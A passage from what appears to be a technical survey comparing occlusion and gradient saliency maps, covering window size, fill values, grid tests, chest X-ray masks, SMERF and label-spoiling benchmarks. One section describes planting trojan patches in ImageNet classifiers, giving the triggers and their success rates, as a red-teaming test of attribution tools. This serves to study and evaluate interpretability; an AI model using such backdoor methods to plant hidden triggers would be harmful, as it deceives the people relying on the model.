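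The window size can also affect how good other methods appear when occlusion maps are the reference. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps to measure faithfulness on 2,510 photographs, and Grad-CAM's rank correlation with them was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. A larger window makes the reference smoother, which would probably help a smooth method such as Grad-CAM. In one photograph shown by Ancona and colleagues, the occlusion map focused on the main subject only with the bigger patches.

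### What to put in the window

A network has no input that means "missing", so researchers use a fill value to stand for missing information. Ancona and colleagues point out that any fill value could also be the value of a real pixel. They used zero, partly because networks often give an output near zero when the whole input is zero. Their digit images ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so filling with zero turned both middle grey.

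In the row of four pixels, changing the fill from 0 to 0.5 halves every drop for the model that adds the pixels up, and its mass accuracy stays the same. For the model with redundant evidence, covering all four pixels now leaves a sum of 2, so the output stays at 1 and the map is blank for every window size. A fill that removes only part of the evidence can therefore produce the same blank map as a window that is too small.

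Pixels similar in colour to the occlusion fill usually receive little attribution, as do pixels similar to the baseline in Integrated Gradients. Deng and colleagues observe that attribution methods tend to overlook dark objects when the reference is black. In photographs of skin, a black fill would change a dark lesion less than the pale skin around it.

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* has a similar problem. Its "fill" is random noise followed by clipping to the range from 0 to 1. Because the pixel values are normalised to an average of 0, clipping sets every darker-than-average pixel to the average colour, while moderately brighter pixels stay almost the same. The procedure would therefore hardly cover a shortcut that is moderately brighter than average.

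A grey or black square can also lower the score because the network wasn't trained on images containing one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, warns that solid colours and zeros create unrealistic tissue textures and misleading results. It suggests blurring the covered area or inpainting it (filling it with plausible generated content). The risk grows with the window size, since a larger square looks less like anything in the training data.

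Another approach is to sample the fill from the surroundings. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, take window-sized patches from around the covered area and estimate the mean and covariance of their pixels. They draw several fills from the corresponding normal distribution and average the model's outputs. Ancona and colleagues had rejected this kind of sampling for their own comparison because they considered it extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed value. A realistic fill can also restore evidence that the window removed. If a window covers half of a lesion, a fill based on nearby pixels may well have the lesion's colour.

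To save time, Uchiyama and colleagues replace the repeated runs of the model with an approximation based on a single gradient:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus w}) \approx \sum_{i \in w} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the fill value. They justify it by assuming that the covered area is small, so that the input changes little. The shortcut gives up occlusion's main advantage, however. For the model with redundant evidence every derivative is zero, so the approximate map is blank even with a window that covers all four pixels.

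### Windows that change shape

A fixed square window suits few objects, and it works especially badly in video because a moving object leaves the covered area after a few frames. Uchiyama and colleagues place rectangular windows at evenly spaced points in the first frame and move them along with the motion between frames. Each window stops if its point leaves the picture. They then group each window with the $K$ others whose movements are most similar and cover the whole group at once.

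Combining windows helps when evidence is redundant. If a network can recognise an action from either a person's arms or their legs, covering one at a time may change nothing, while a combined window can hide both. The method still requires choosing settings, including the size of the rectangles, the spacing of the points and $K$. Two people walking in the same direction might also fall in one combined window, and the map could then not show which of them mattered.

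For still images, RISE hides many cells of a random grid at once, weights each pattern by the class score that remains, and averages the patterns. It can catch evidence in separate places, which a sliding square cannot, but cell size still matters, much as window size does. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) found that grids with fewer than about 6 cells on a side gave stable but coarse maps, while grids with more than 12 needed over 10,000 patterns to avoid noisy maps. On an image 224 pixels wide, these limits are cells about 37 and 19 pixels wide. Small cells are also less likely to hide a whole feature in a given pattern.

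Sakowicz replaced the squares with irregular polygons. On ImageNet photographs, this modestly improved results in tests that delete or insert the highest-valued pixels. Results on the pointing game improved only with large cells. Irregular shapes therefore reduce the effect of a poor cell size, but the choice of size still matters.

### Window choices in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still mostly pick one window and keep it. Their reasons vary, and the best of them come from knowledge of the data.

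*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) explains a network that recognises disturbances in mains electricity. The occlusion window is 64 samples, which is exactly one mains cycle because the recordings have 3,200 samples per second and the mains frequency is 50 cycles per second. The stride is 8 samples, an eighth of a cycle, and both settings are the same in all experiments.

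One cycle is a natural window length for this signal and can be chosen without masks, but it is long for a brief disturbance. If a spike lasts 8 samples and the output adds up the evidence in it, a 64-sample window gives a mass accuracy of only about 0.12, even when the highest values are in the right place. A wide window may be one reason occlusion had such a low mass accuracy in Chen and colleagues' voltage recordings.

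Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, studied a network that detects depression from electrical activity at 19 points on the scalp. The network receives two-second segments of 400 samples per channel. They set a window of 50 samples (a quarter of a second) to zero in one channel at a time, and moved the window in steps of 25 samples. They argue that larger windows may hide where the relevant activity is, and that smaller ones may not disturb features that are spread out over time.

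The argument is sound, but it supports many other sizes equally well. A quarter of a second holds two and a half cycles of a 10-hertz brain wave but only half a cycle of a 2-hertz wave, so the window removes fast and slow rhythms to different degrees. It also covers one channel at a time, and neighbouring points on the scalp often record similar activity. If the network can get the same information from the next channel, a small drop doesn't show that the covered channel was irrelevant. Šarčević and Frid note that covering parts of a recording may produce inputs unlike the training data. In their preliminary analysis, the attributions over time were unstable, so they mainly report averages per channel, which depend less on precise timing.

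Windows can also be very large. *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) divides a velocity field into four equal zones, sets one zone to zero at a time and measures how much the network's prediction error rises. This needs only four extra runs and suits the paper's purpose of ranking the zones, but such large windows would be a poor basis for an overlap score. If the relevant region filled 5% of the input and lay within one zone, a map that spread all its attribution evenly over that zone would have a mass accuracy of 0.20.

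*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) comes closest to testing window size against features known to be relevant or irrelevant. It explains machine-fault classifiers by grouping neighbouring features into patches, which makes the calculation much faster. In simulated data with one component that indicated the fault and another that did not, the smaller patches separated the two, but the largest patches made their attributions indistinguishable. The paper therefore advises against excessively large patches.

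### Choosing and reporting a window

Researchers could choose the window that gives occlusion the highest overlap score, but they would then be tuning the method on the masks that grade it. In the four-pixel example, that would select a window of 1 for one model and 4 for the other, and occlusion would look perfect both times. Setting the window to the average size of the objects in the masks lets the same information in less openly. A fairer procedure has five steps:

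1. **Choose a range of sizes before looking at the masks.** Known units such as a mains cycle are a good starting point. Without one, a range from about 2% to 25% of the image's width covers roughly the same sizes as the test by Bansal and colleagues.
2. **Fix one main size from the model's behaviour.** One option is the smallest window that lowers the class score by some set amount, such as 10%, in most of a separate group of images. This rule would also select 1 and 4 in the example, without using the masks. It isn't foolproof, since an unnatural fill can lower the score by itself, so the choice should hold up with a second fill.
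3. **Calculate the score at every size in the range.** The five sizes that Bansal and colleagues used take about 22,000 runs of the model per image at a stride of 3, so a random sample of images may have to do.
4. **Report blank maps separately.** Small windows fail on objects with redundant evidence, and leaving those images out of the average makes small windows look better than they are. The spread across sizes for individual images belongs in the report too, because the average can stay steady while many single results change.
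5. **State all the settings.** These are the window in pixels and as a share of the input, the stride, the fill value and whether it applies before or after normalisation, the treatment of borders, and whether each drop goes to the centre pixel or to every covered pixel. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies on the same principle, that a map means little without the assumptions behind it.

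If occlusion scores higher than gradient saliency at every window size in the range, the window size is unlikely to explain the difference. If the order changes within the range, a claim that one method is better holds only for some of those sizes.

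## Gradient saliency and occlusion compared in experiments

Planted features allow a fair test of gradient saliency against occlusion, because the experimenters know where the feature is and can check that the network depends on it. Tests that use hand-drawn masks on real images are closer to how doctors and engineers use attribution maps, but an accurate map may score low in them because the network relies on features outside the mask. Occlusion did very well on planted patches but did not come first on chest X-rays with regions outlined by radiologists.

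### Planted patches

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an ImageNet classifier for two more epochs on altered data. They pasted a 64-by-64-pixel patch into one in every 3,000 photographs and gave those photographs a false label. Security researchers call the result a trojan, a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

On new photographs, a smiley face trojan patch changed the prediction to "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a clownfish patch changed it to "albatross" 93.3% of the time. Two other patches each affected only one class. A green star changed the prediction for wallets to "orangutan" (98.0%), and a strawberry changed the prediction for red wolves to "goose" (92.0%). An accurate map for one of these changed predictions should therefore highlight the patch.

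The patches appeared at random positions, so a map couldn't score well by always highlighting the middle of the image. Casper and colleagues also blurred the patches' edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to detect a sharp border instead of the picture inside it.

They then ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, an open-source library, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same planted patches. Ten of the methods use gradients, and the other six measure the effect of changing the input. They calculated the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the mask of the patch, using 100 photographs with patches. They also scored an edge detector as a baseline, which marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the network.

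Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it slightly on average: gradient saliency, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling. Gradient saliency was the only gradient-based method among the five. Integrated Gradients and LRP, which had scored well above gradient saliency on CLEVR-XAI, did not beat the edge detector on average.

Feature ablation is similar to occlusion. It also replaces parts of the input and records the change in the output, but it removes features one at a time or in preset groups instead of sliding a window. If it removed single pixels in these experiments, the gap between the two methods comes from the difference in window size.

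### A second score for the same patches

*EIS IV a spotlight on feature attribution saliency*, a post by one of the study's authors, scores the 16 methods differently, using the average absolute difference (L1 distance) between the map and the mask. It also adds a blank map of zeros as a second baseline. Most methods scored better than the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion scored worse than the blank map almost every time.

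Losing to a blank map sounds damning, but the arithmetic makes it less so. Let $K$ be the number of pixels in the patch, and suppose that no value in the map exceeds 1. The total distance from the mask is

$$D = \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} (1 - a_i) + \sum_{i \notin \text{patch}} |a_i| = K - \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} a_i + \sum_{i \notin \text{patch}} |a_i|$$

A blank map has $D = K$, so a map without negative values scores better only if it puts more attribution on the patch than everywhere else combined, meaning a mass accuracy above 0.5. The patch fills 8.2% of the image, so a map could put 40% of its attribution there, nearly five times the share that a uniform map would, and still score worse than the blank map. The post makes the related point that a map can alert a person to the trigger without covering all of it. It adds that the blank map is also easy to beat, since a map that highlights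 only one pixel of the patch would score better.

Correlation and L1 distance reward different kinds of map. Here are two invented ones for the same 64-pixel patch in an image 224 pixels wide:

| Map | Mass accuracy | Correlation | L1 distance (blank map = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the patch's pixels at 1, the rest of the image at 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| A square 96 pixels wide, centred on the patch, at 1 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

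The broad square scores better than the scattered pixels on correlation but worse on L1 distance. Occlusion maps tend to look like the square and gradient maps like the scattered pixels, so a better correlation score alone would be weak evidence for occlusion. Occlusion scored better on both measures, which is harder to attribute to the smoothness of its maps.

Casper and colleagues do not report the size of the occlusion window, and neither does the post. The blank-map result gives only a rough upper limit, which depends on how the network detects the patch. If the network adds up evidence evenly across a 64-pixel patch, a square window has to be narrower than about 56 pixels to keep more than half of the attribution on the patch. If the network can recognise the patch from any visible part, only windows that cover the whole patch lower the output, and the limit is about 90 pixels. Both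 figures assume that each pixel's attribution is the average drop in output from the windows that cover it. Many widths fit within these limits, so the published results don't show whether occlusion would have won with a window half or twice as wide.

The patches also suit occlusion particularly well. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to perform poorly on small features, large features and sets of features, but each of their test images has a single compact square of moderate size. They also note that a trojan may be much easier to find than an ordinary flaw, because planting one tends to create a strong association.

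Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) also planted triggers in *What Do You See?*, and only one of the seven methods they tested could identify the entire trigger with high confidence. Some low scores may come from the software rather than the methods themselves, though. *XAI-Units* (2025) builds small networks with known behaviour to check whether a method gives the right answer, and it found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library. Casper and colleagues used all 16 methods off the shelf, so their ranking partly reflects how well each method was implemented.

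### Grids in which some photographs cannot matter

Planting a feature shows where attribution should go, while the grid tests of Rao and colleagues establish where it should not go.

Rao and colleagues based their grids of four photographs on an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG). Despite its name, GridPG is a form of mass accuracy. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, so a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. The team made 2,000 maps per method, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Their occlusion window was 16 pixels wide, with a stride of 8 pixels.

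Gradient saliency maps of the input pixels were nearly as likely to place positive attribution outside the correct photograph as inside it. Occlusion improved when Rao and colleagues applied it to later layers of the network.

However, an accurate attribution map can get a poor GridPG score. The network takes the whole grid as input, so any of the four photographs can affect the output. In one grid, two of the photographs showed dogs of different breeds, and the occlusion map for one dog also highlighted the other. The network had classified both correctly on their own, but in the grid the second dog's features did influence the score for the first. GridPG therefore penalized the map for correctly highlighting those features.

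Their own test, DiFull (short for "fully disconnect"), is the experiment mentioned earlier. It removes that possibility by letting each photograph affect only its own output. One class appears twice, in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network uses it.

Gradient saliency passes almost by definition. If the output $f$ depends only on the photograph in cell $c$, then for every pixel outside that cell

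$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

Occlusion passes for the same reason. Covering pixels that can't affect the output leaves it unchanged, so $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus w}) = 0$ for every window that lies entirely outside the cell. Windows that straddle a border are the exception, but with a 16-pixel window and a stride of 8, they extend only 8 pixels into the next photograph, which is 224 pixels wide. If the evidence were spread evenly over the photograph in the top left corner, occlusion would score about 0.98.

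The spill grows when the window is larger relative to the photograph. At the last convolutional layer of VGG19, each photograph is a grid 14 cells wide, and Rao and colleagues used a window 5 cells wide. That window covers more than a third of the photograph's width, compared with 7% at the input. The score dropped slightly.

Grad-CAM fails at the late layer where it is usually applied because it gives every detection in a grid the same weight. Suppose one grid in that layer responds to butterflies, which appear in the top left and bottom right corners, but only the top left one is connected to the output. Grad-CAM gives both butterflies the same attribution and scores 0.50. Gradient×Input at the same layer multiplies each detection by its own gradient, which is zero for the disconnected butterfly, and scores 1.00.

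RISE fails for a different reason, which is that it also gives high scores to pixels in the disconnected photographs. It scores a pixel by averaging the class score over the random patterns that leave that pixel visible. Suppose this average is 0.6 for each pixel in the connected photograph and 0.5 for each pixel in the other three. Every connected pixel ranks above every disconnected one, but mass accuracy is only 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.29. In practice the random patterns also add noise. RISE located the right photograph well in about half of the grids and produced noisy maps for the rest.

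LRP also did well, but without the same guarantee. Gradient saliency and occlusion give identical maps for any two networks that compute the same function, while LRP can give different ones. Rao and colleagues point out that someone could construct an equivalent network in which LRP assigns relevance to the disconnected photographs.

DiFull exposes false attribution well, but it can't show whether gradient saliency or occlusion is better, since both pass. It also requires little of a map within the target photograph, so one that shaded the whole photograph evenly, including grass and sky, would score 1.00. The original version of the work, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022), gives as its main limitation that nobody knows which attributions within the target photograph are correct.

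### Comparing maps at the same scale

When computed on input pixels, gradient saliency scores near-perfectly on DiFull but near chance on GridPG. Noise explains part of this difference. Neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients, and the useful pattern appears only when many gradients are added together. Occlusion changes all the pixels in a window at once, so it combines their effects automatically.

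The blur that lifted Integrated Gradients above Grad-CAM in Rao and colleagues' grids also changed which images the method did well on. On VGG11, the rank correlation between its scores and Grad-CAM's rose from 0.34 to 0.80. After blurring, the two methods mostly succeeded on the same grids, which they had not done before, so much of their apparent disagreement was a difference in spatial scale. The extended version of the paper reports a similar rise on VGG19, from 0.3 to 0.78.

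The same could be true of gradients and occlusion. For a model that is close to linear over the area of a window, the connection is exact enough to calculate. Let $g_j$ be the derivative with respect to pixel $j$ and $u_j$ the pixel's value minus the fill value. Covering a window lowers the output by the sum of $g_j u_j$ over its pixels. In a row of pixels with a stride of 1, averaging over the $w$ windows that cover pixel $i$ gives

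$$a_i \approx \sum_{|i-j| < w} \left(1 - \frac{|i-j|}{w}\right) g_j\,u_j$$

With a fill value of zero, $g_j u_j$ is the Gradient×Input map, and the occlusion map is that map blurred with a triangular filter. For a window of 3, the filter's weights are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

The row of four relevant pixels from the previous section shows the effect. When the model adds up the pixels, Gradient×Input has a mass accuracy of 1.00, and occlusion with a window of 3 has 0.78. Blurring the Gradient×Input map with the filter above gives exactly the occlusion map, and therefore the same 0.78, because the two methods measure the same thing here at different scales.

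A finer scale helped the gradient map here because the map had no noise. With noise, a coarser scale does better. For example, suppose a map is 1 on a planted patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 0 elsewhere, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel. Its correlation with the mask is 0.26. Averaging the map over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels that line up with the patch cuts the noise's standard deviation to an eighth and raises the correlation to 0.91, with no change to the network or the attribution method.

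Casper and colleagues describe no smoothing of their gradient maps, so some of occlusion's lead on the planted patches could come from this kind of averaging. A fairer comparison would blur the gradient map to match each occlusion window:

1. Calculate Gradient×Input with the same fill value that occlusion uses, and sum the colour channels with their signs.
2. Blur the result with the filter that matches the window. For images, this means applying the triangular filter horizontally and then vertically. If the occlusion code assigns each drop to the centre pixel, a plain average over the window is the right match.
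3. Only then remove negative values or take absolute values, for the blurred map and the occlusion map alike.
4. Score both maps at every window size in the range.

If the scores agree at each window size, scale explains the original gap. Any remaining gap comes from the model's nonlinearity. The model with redundant evidence from the previous section is an extreme case. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so blurring can't recover the four pixels, but occlusion with a window of 4 finds them all. A comparison at matched scales would separate this advantage of occlusion from the effect of scale.

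Plain gradient saliency fits this scheme less well because it takes absolute values before the blur, so positive and negative noise can't cancel, and it ignores how far each pixel is from the fill value. It can still be included as a separate entry, with the same blur.

The blur also has to suit the size of the feature. If attribution were spread evenly over a 64-pixel patch, the 257-pixel filter that worked on whole photographs would leave only about 15% of it on the patch. Blurring helped Integrated Gradients but not Gradient×Input on networks with batch normalisation, so the comparison above may need Integrated Gradients as a third method for those networks.

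### Chest X-rays outlined by radiologists

CheXlocalize is a public set of chest X-rays in which radiologists have outlined ten kinds of finding, from an enlarged heart to pacemakers and tubes. Its creators compared human experts with seven attribution methods: occlusion, Integrated Gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM, its variants Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. They did not include plain gradient saliency, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are the closest substitutes.

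Two radiologists drew the masks for the 668 test images. Three others outlined the same findings separately, and their scores against the masks serve as a human benchmark. For the main comparison, the researchers used DenseNet121, a common image network, and combined maps from many saved versions of it. They scored the maps by IoU and by the pointing game, which they call the hit rate.

All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, whereas occlusion stood out on the planted patches. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% below.

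Results varied widely between findings, which the averages don't show. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% below the human level for lung lesions, which are often small, and 128.1% above it for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The network recognised pacemakers, tubes and other devices easily, with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but Grad-CAM's IoU for them was only 0.163 and its hit rate 0.355.

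Size and shape account for part of this. The researchers scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line to Grad-CAM's IoU:

| Property of the finding | Change in IoU from the lowest to the highest value |
|---|---|
| Size, as a share of the image | +0.566 |
| Elongation | −0.425 |
| Irregular outline | −0.256 |
| Number of separate areas | No significant effect |

They fitted each property by itself, so the effects may overlap. A tube, for example, is long and also covers little of the image.

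These results are for Grad-CAM, but occlusion probably had the same difficulty, because its map was even coarser. The window and stride were both 40 pixels, so images 320 pixels wide give a grid of 8 by 8 values, compared with 14 by 14 for Grad-CAM. If a lesion 20 pixels across lies inside one window and the thresholded map highlights exactly that window, the IoU is 400/1,600, or 0.25. If the lesion sits on the corner where four windows meet and all four are highlighted, the IoU is 0.06. Occlusion would have found the lesion in both cases, despite the low scores. A smaller stride would have given a finer map but required more runs of the network.

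For the IoU scores with DenseNet121, the researchers smoothed the attribution maps with filters 100 pixels wide for Integrated Gradients, 80 for LRP and 50 for DeepLIFT. They chose these widths on a separate set of 234 images with masks. They describe no such tuning for the 40-pixel occlusion window, so Grad-CAM's lead over occlusion could partly reflect that choice of window size.

They did not smooth the maps before computing the hit rate, reasoning that noise does not matter when only one pixel counts. That seems wrong, because the brightest pixel in a noisy map is often just the largest noise spike, and most of the image lies outside the finding. The hit rates of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT may therefore understate how well those methods can locate the finding.

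The researchers also acknowledge that the network, rather than the attribution method, could cause a poor score, a problem that the planted patches avoid.

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, used the same masks to test a network that leaves less room for such doubt. Their model cuts the X-ray into 64 patches, each 64 pixels wide, and classifies every patch separately. The output before the final conversion to a probability is the plain average of the patch scores $z_i$:

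$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

The map shows these scores directly. Occlusion with a window that exactly covers one patch would produce the same map, shifted and rescaled, with the same peak. If a filler patch has the score $z_0$, covering patch $i$ lowers the output by $(z_i - z_0)/64$. The patches do not interact, so there are no interactions for occlusion to miss or mix up.

The patch map's average hit rate was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on a conventional network with the same backbone. The two networks diagnosed about equally well (AUROC of 0.907 and 0.908, respectively). But the comparison changes both the network and the attribution method, so the higher hit rate may mean that the patch network relies on more relevant parts of the image, that its map shows more accurately which parts it relies on, or both. Wienholt and colleagues compared their maps only with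 Grad-CAM and its variants. Running occlusion with a 64-pixel window on the conventional network would help to separate the two explanations.

### Words instead of pixels

For text, the smallest natural occlusion window is one word. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient gives a value for each number. To get a single score per word, researchers usually either take the norm of these values, which loses the sign, or multiply each value by the corresponding number and add up the results, which is Gradient×Input.

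If a model treats input words almost independently, as Ancona and colleagues' shallow film-review network did, the methods produce such similar maps that agreement with rationales can't distinguish them.

Even then, the two families can differ depending on which output the researcher explains. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) lists the choice of output and the processing of maps among the factors that make comparisons unreliable. Suppose a model scores a review containing "superb", "moving" and "pleasant" by adding 4, 4 and 1 for those words and subtracting 3. It then converts the total of 6 into a probability of 0.9975 that the review is positive.

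| Map | superb | moving | pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of the total | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Occlusion of the probability | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.004 |
| Gradient×Input for the total | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient×Input for the probability | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0025 |

The gradient maps keep the ratio of 4 to 1 because switching to the probability multiplies every value by the same small number. In the occlusion map, the ratio rises to about 28 to 1, because removing "pleasant" hardly changes a probability so close to 1, while removing "superb" lowers it to 0.88.

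Suppose the annotators marked all three words and the researcher highlights every word above a tenth of the map's maximum. Both gradient maps and occlusion of the total get a token F1 of 1.00. Occlusion of the probability misses "pleasant" and gets 0.80. A table with only "occlusion 0.80, gradients 1.00" would make gradients seem to agree better with the annotators, but the whole difference comes from using the probability as the output instead of the total.

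Longer windows bring back the trade-off between spill and redundancy. If either "superb" or "moving" were enough for the model's prediction, removing one word at a time might barely change it. Covering a whole clause would hide both words, but it would also give "the" and "and" the same attribution as "superb" and "moving".

### Who came first

The results depend on the test at least as much as on the method. No row in the table below compares gradient saliency and occlusion at matched scales, and occlusion's two clear wins both come from the same set of planted patches.

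| Test | Networks | Score | Occlusion window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted 64-pixel patches | ResNet-50, VGG-19 | Correlation with the mask | Not reported | Occlusion ahead, and the only method that consistently beat an edge detector. Gradient saliency beat it modestly on average |
| Planted 64-pixel patches | Networks with planted patches | L1 distance from the mask | Not reported | Occlusion ahead, and the only method that consistently beat a blank map |
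| GridPG | VGG19, ResNet152 | Share of positive attribution on the right photograph | 16 pixels, stride 8 | LRP best overall. Gradient saliency poor at the input |
| DiFull | VGG19, ResNet152 | Same, with the other photographs disconnected | 16 pixels, stride 8 | No winner: gradient saliency and occlusion both do well by construction |
| Chest X-rays | DenseNet121 | IoU and hit rate | 40 pixels, stride 40 | Grad-CAM generally best, and all seven methods below radiologists. Gradient saliency not tested |

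## When the marked region is not what the model uses

An overlap score can make a map look less or more accurate than it is. If a model relies on the background, an accurate map scores badly against a mask of the object. A map that simply highlights objects scores well, regardless of what the model relies on.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove. Suppose the network takes 80% of its evidence from those two and 20% from the bat. A perfect map then has a mass accuracy of 0.20 against a mask of the bat, while a program that outlines bats without using the network gets 1.00. The score is therefore least reliable when a model relies on something unexpected, which is what people often use attribution maps to find.

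Both problems may occur in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026), which trained a network to classify tumours in brain scans and reached 97.9% accuracy. The paper divides each map's mass accuracy by the tumour's share of the image, so a score of 1 is chance level. Its own method had a median score of 4.20 for meningiomas but only 1.73 for gliomas, although the tumours were similar in size. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and make it swell. The network may therefore use signs of a glioma that lie outside the mask. The scores alone can't confirm this, because less accurate maps for gliomas would produce the same gap.

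LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had the best pointing game result of the eight existing methods in that study (30.7%). But when the researchers randomised the weights of the network's final classifying layer, LayerCAM's maps hardly changed. The new maps had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM. The earlier layers could still detect tumours, and LayerCAM apparently shows what those layers detect more than how the classifier uses it.

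### Networks that follow a known rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar built a benchmark called SMERF to remove the uncertainty about what the network uses. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. An image can contain the letter A, the letter B or neither, with or without a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and with or without a small box (4 by 4 pixels), which gives 12 combinations.

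They trained networks on seven labelling rules, including these four:

| Rule for the label | What the map should highlight |
|---|---|
| 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | The large box |
| 0 for A, 1 for B | The letter |
| 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | Both boxes |
| With the large box: 1 if the small box is also present, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for A, 1 for B | The boxes if the large one is present, otherwise the letter |

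For every rule, they tested the network on new images of each combination. Accuracy was always at least 90% and usually close to 100%. Many combinations differ by a single object, so these tests also confirmed which objects changed the prediction.

Mass accuracy was calculated for the relevant objects and the irrelevant share for the others, and a map counted as successful if its mass accuracy exceeded 0.5. When the rule depended on one object, most methods passed on average, but gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Scores also fell as more objects appeared in the image, even though the rule stayed the same.

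Results were worse for the five rules that involve several objects. Average mass accuracy was mostly below 0.5, and no method succeeded on every combination, except a version of LRP on the rule about both boxes. Irrelevant objects sometimes received more attribution than relevant ones. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not tell from its maps which rule the network followed.

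The threshold of 0.5 is demanding for such small objects. A uniform map would put only 2.4% of its attribution on the large box, so a map that puts 40% there fails the test but is still quite informative. The comparison between relevant and irrelevant objects is better evidence of failure.

Even when the rule is known, the right map depends partly on what "used" means. For example, under the last rule in the table, the network answers 0 for an image with the large box and a B but no small box. It does so because of the large box and would give the same answer without the letter, so the mask contains only the large box. For this rule, 13 of the 15 method variants scored lowest on this combination, usually because they gave more attribution to the letter.

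Some of those methods may have been measuring something else. Shapley values, which DeepSHAP approximates, average an object's effect over all the orders in which the objects could be added to an empty image. Suppose the network outputs 0 for an empty image, which the rule leaves undefined. Adding the B to the empty image raises the output by 1, and adding it after the box changes nothing, so its average effect is 0.5. Adding the box first changes nothing, and adding it after the B lowers the output by 1, so its average effect is −0.5. The two attributions are equal in size, so mass accuracy on absolute values is 0.50 even for exact Shapley values.

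SMERF did not include occlusion, which would highlight only the large box here and match the mask. It would not match if the image also contained the small box. The answer would then be 1, and covering the large box would leave it at 1 because the network would then use the letter. Occlusion would therefore assign no attribution to the large box, although the mask includes it. Mass accuracy would still be 1.00, but IoU would be 16/116, or 0.14.

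### Making the original image useless

SMERF's images are very simple. With real photographs, it is harder to guarantee that a network uses a particular region, even if the region predicts the label perfectly. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset and trained models on it to know which features the models relied on more. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a model might not use a predictive object if the background predicts the label equally well. They tested this on another published dataset, which paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds, and found that a network trained on it was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both.

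Their solution is to spoil the labels first. In a task with two classes, each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one. No model that uses only the original content can then have an expected accuracy above

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

At $r = 0.5$, nothing in the original photograph predicts the new label. Zhou and colleagues then alter part of the image according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image in one class. A network whose accuracy is much higher than $p^*$ must be using the alteration. With 200 test images and $r = 0.5$, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by chance is below 1 in $10^{43}$.

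One experiment used 100 ResNet-34 networks trained on pairs of similar bird species. Each network's images had one of five alterations: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and an accurate map for those networks should have put nearly all its attribution on the altered region.

None of the five methods tested (gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) worked consistently. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, was the best. On average it put 69% of its attribution on a region that covered 40% of the image, only 1.7 times what a uniform map would put there. It also worked better on more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with the ones they can't easily see.

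A missing watermark is also informative, like the empty corners in the clothing images, so the marked region includes the places where a watermark could have appeared. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, can hide an existing watermark but cannot add a missing one. A map may therefore mislead people about why a network answered "no watermark".

Zhou and colleagues also addressed partial reliance, where nobody knows how the attribution should be divided. They varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird itself became more and more informative. For a network with perfect accuracy, the altered region's Shapley share of the performance must be at least

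$$1.5 - r$$

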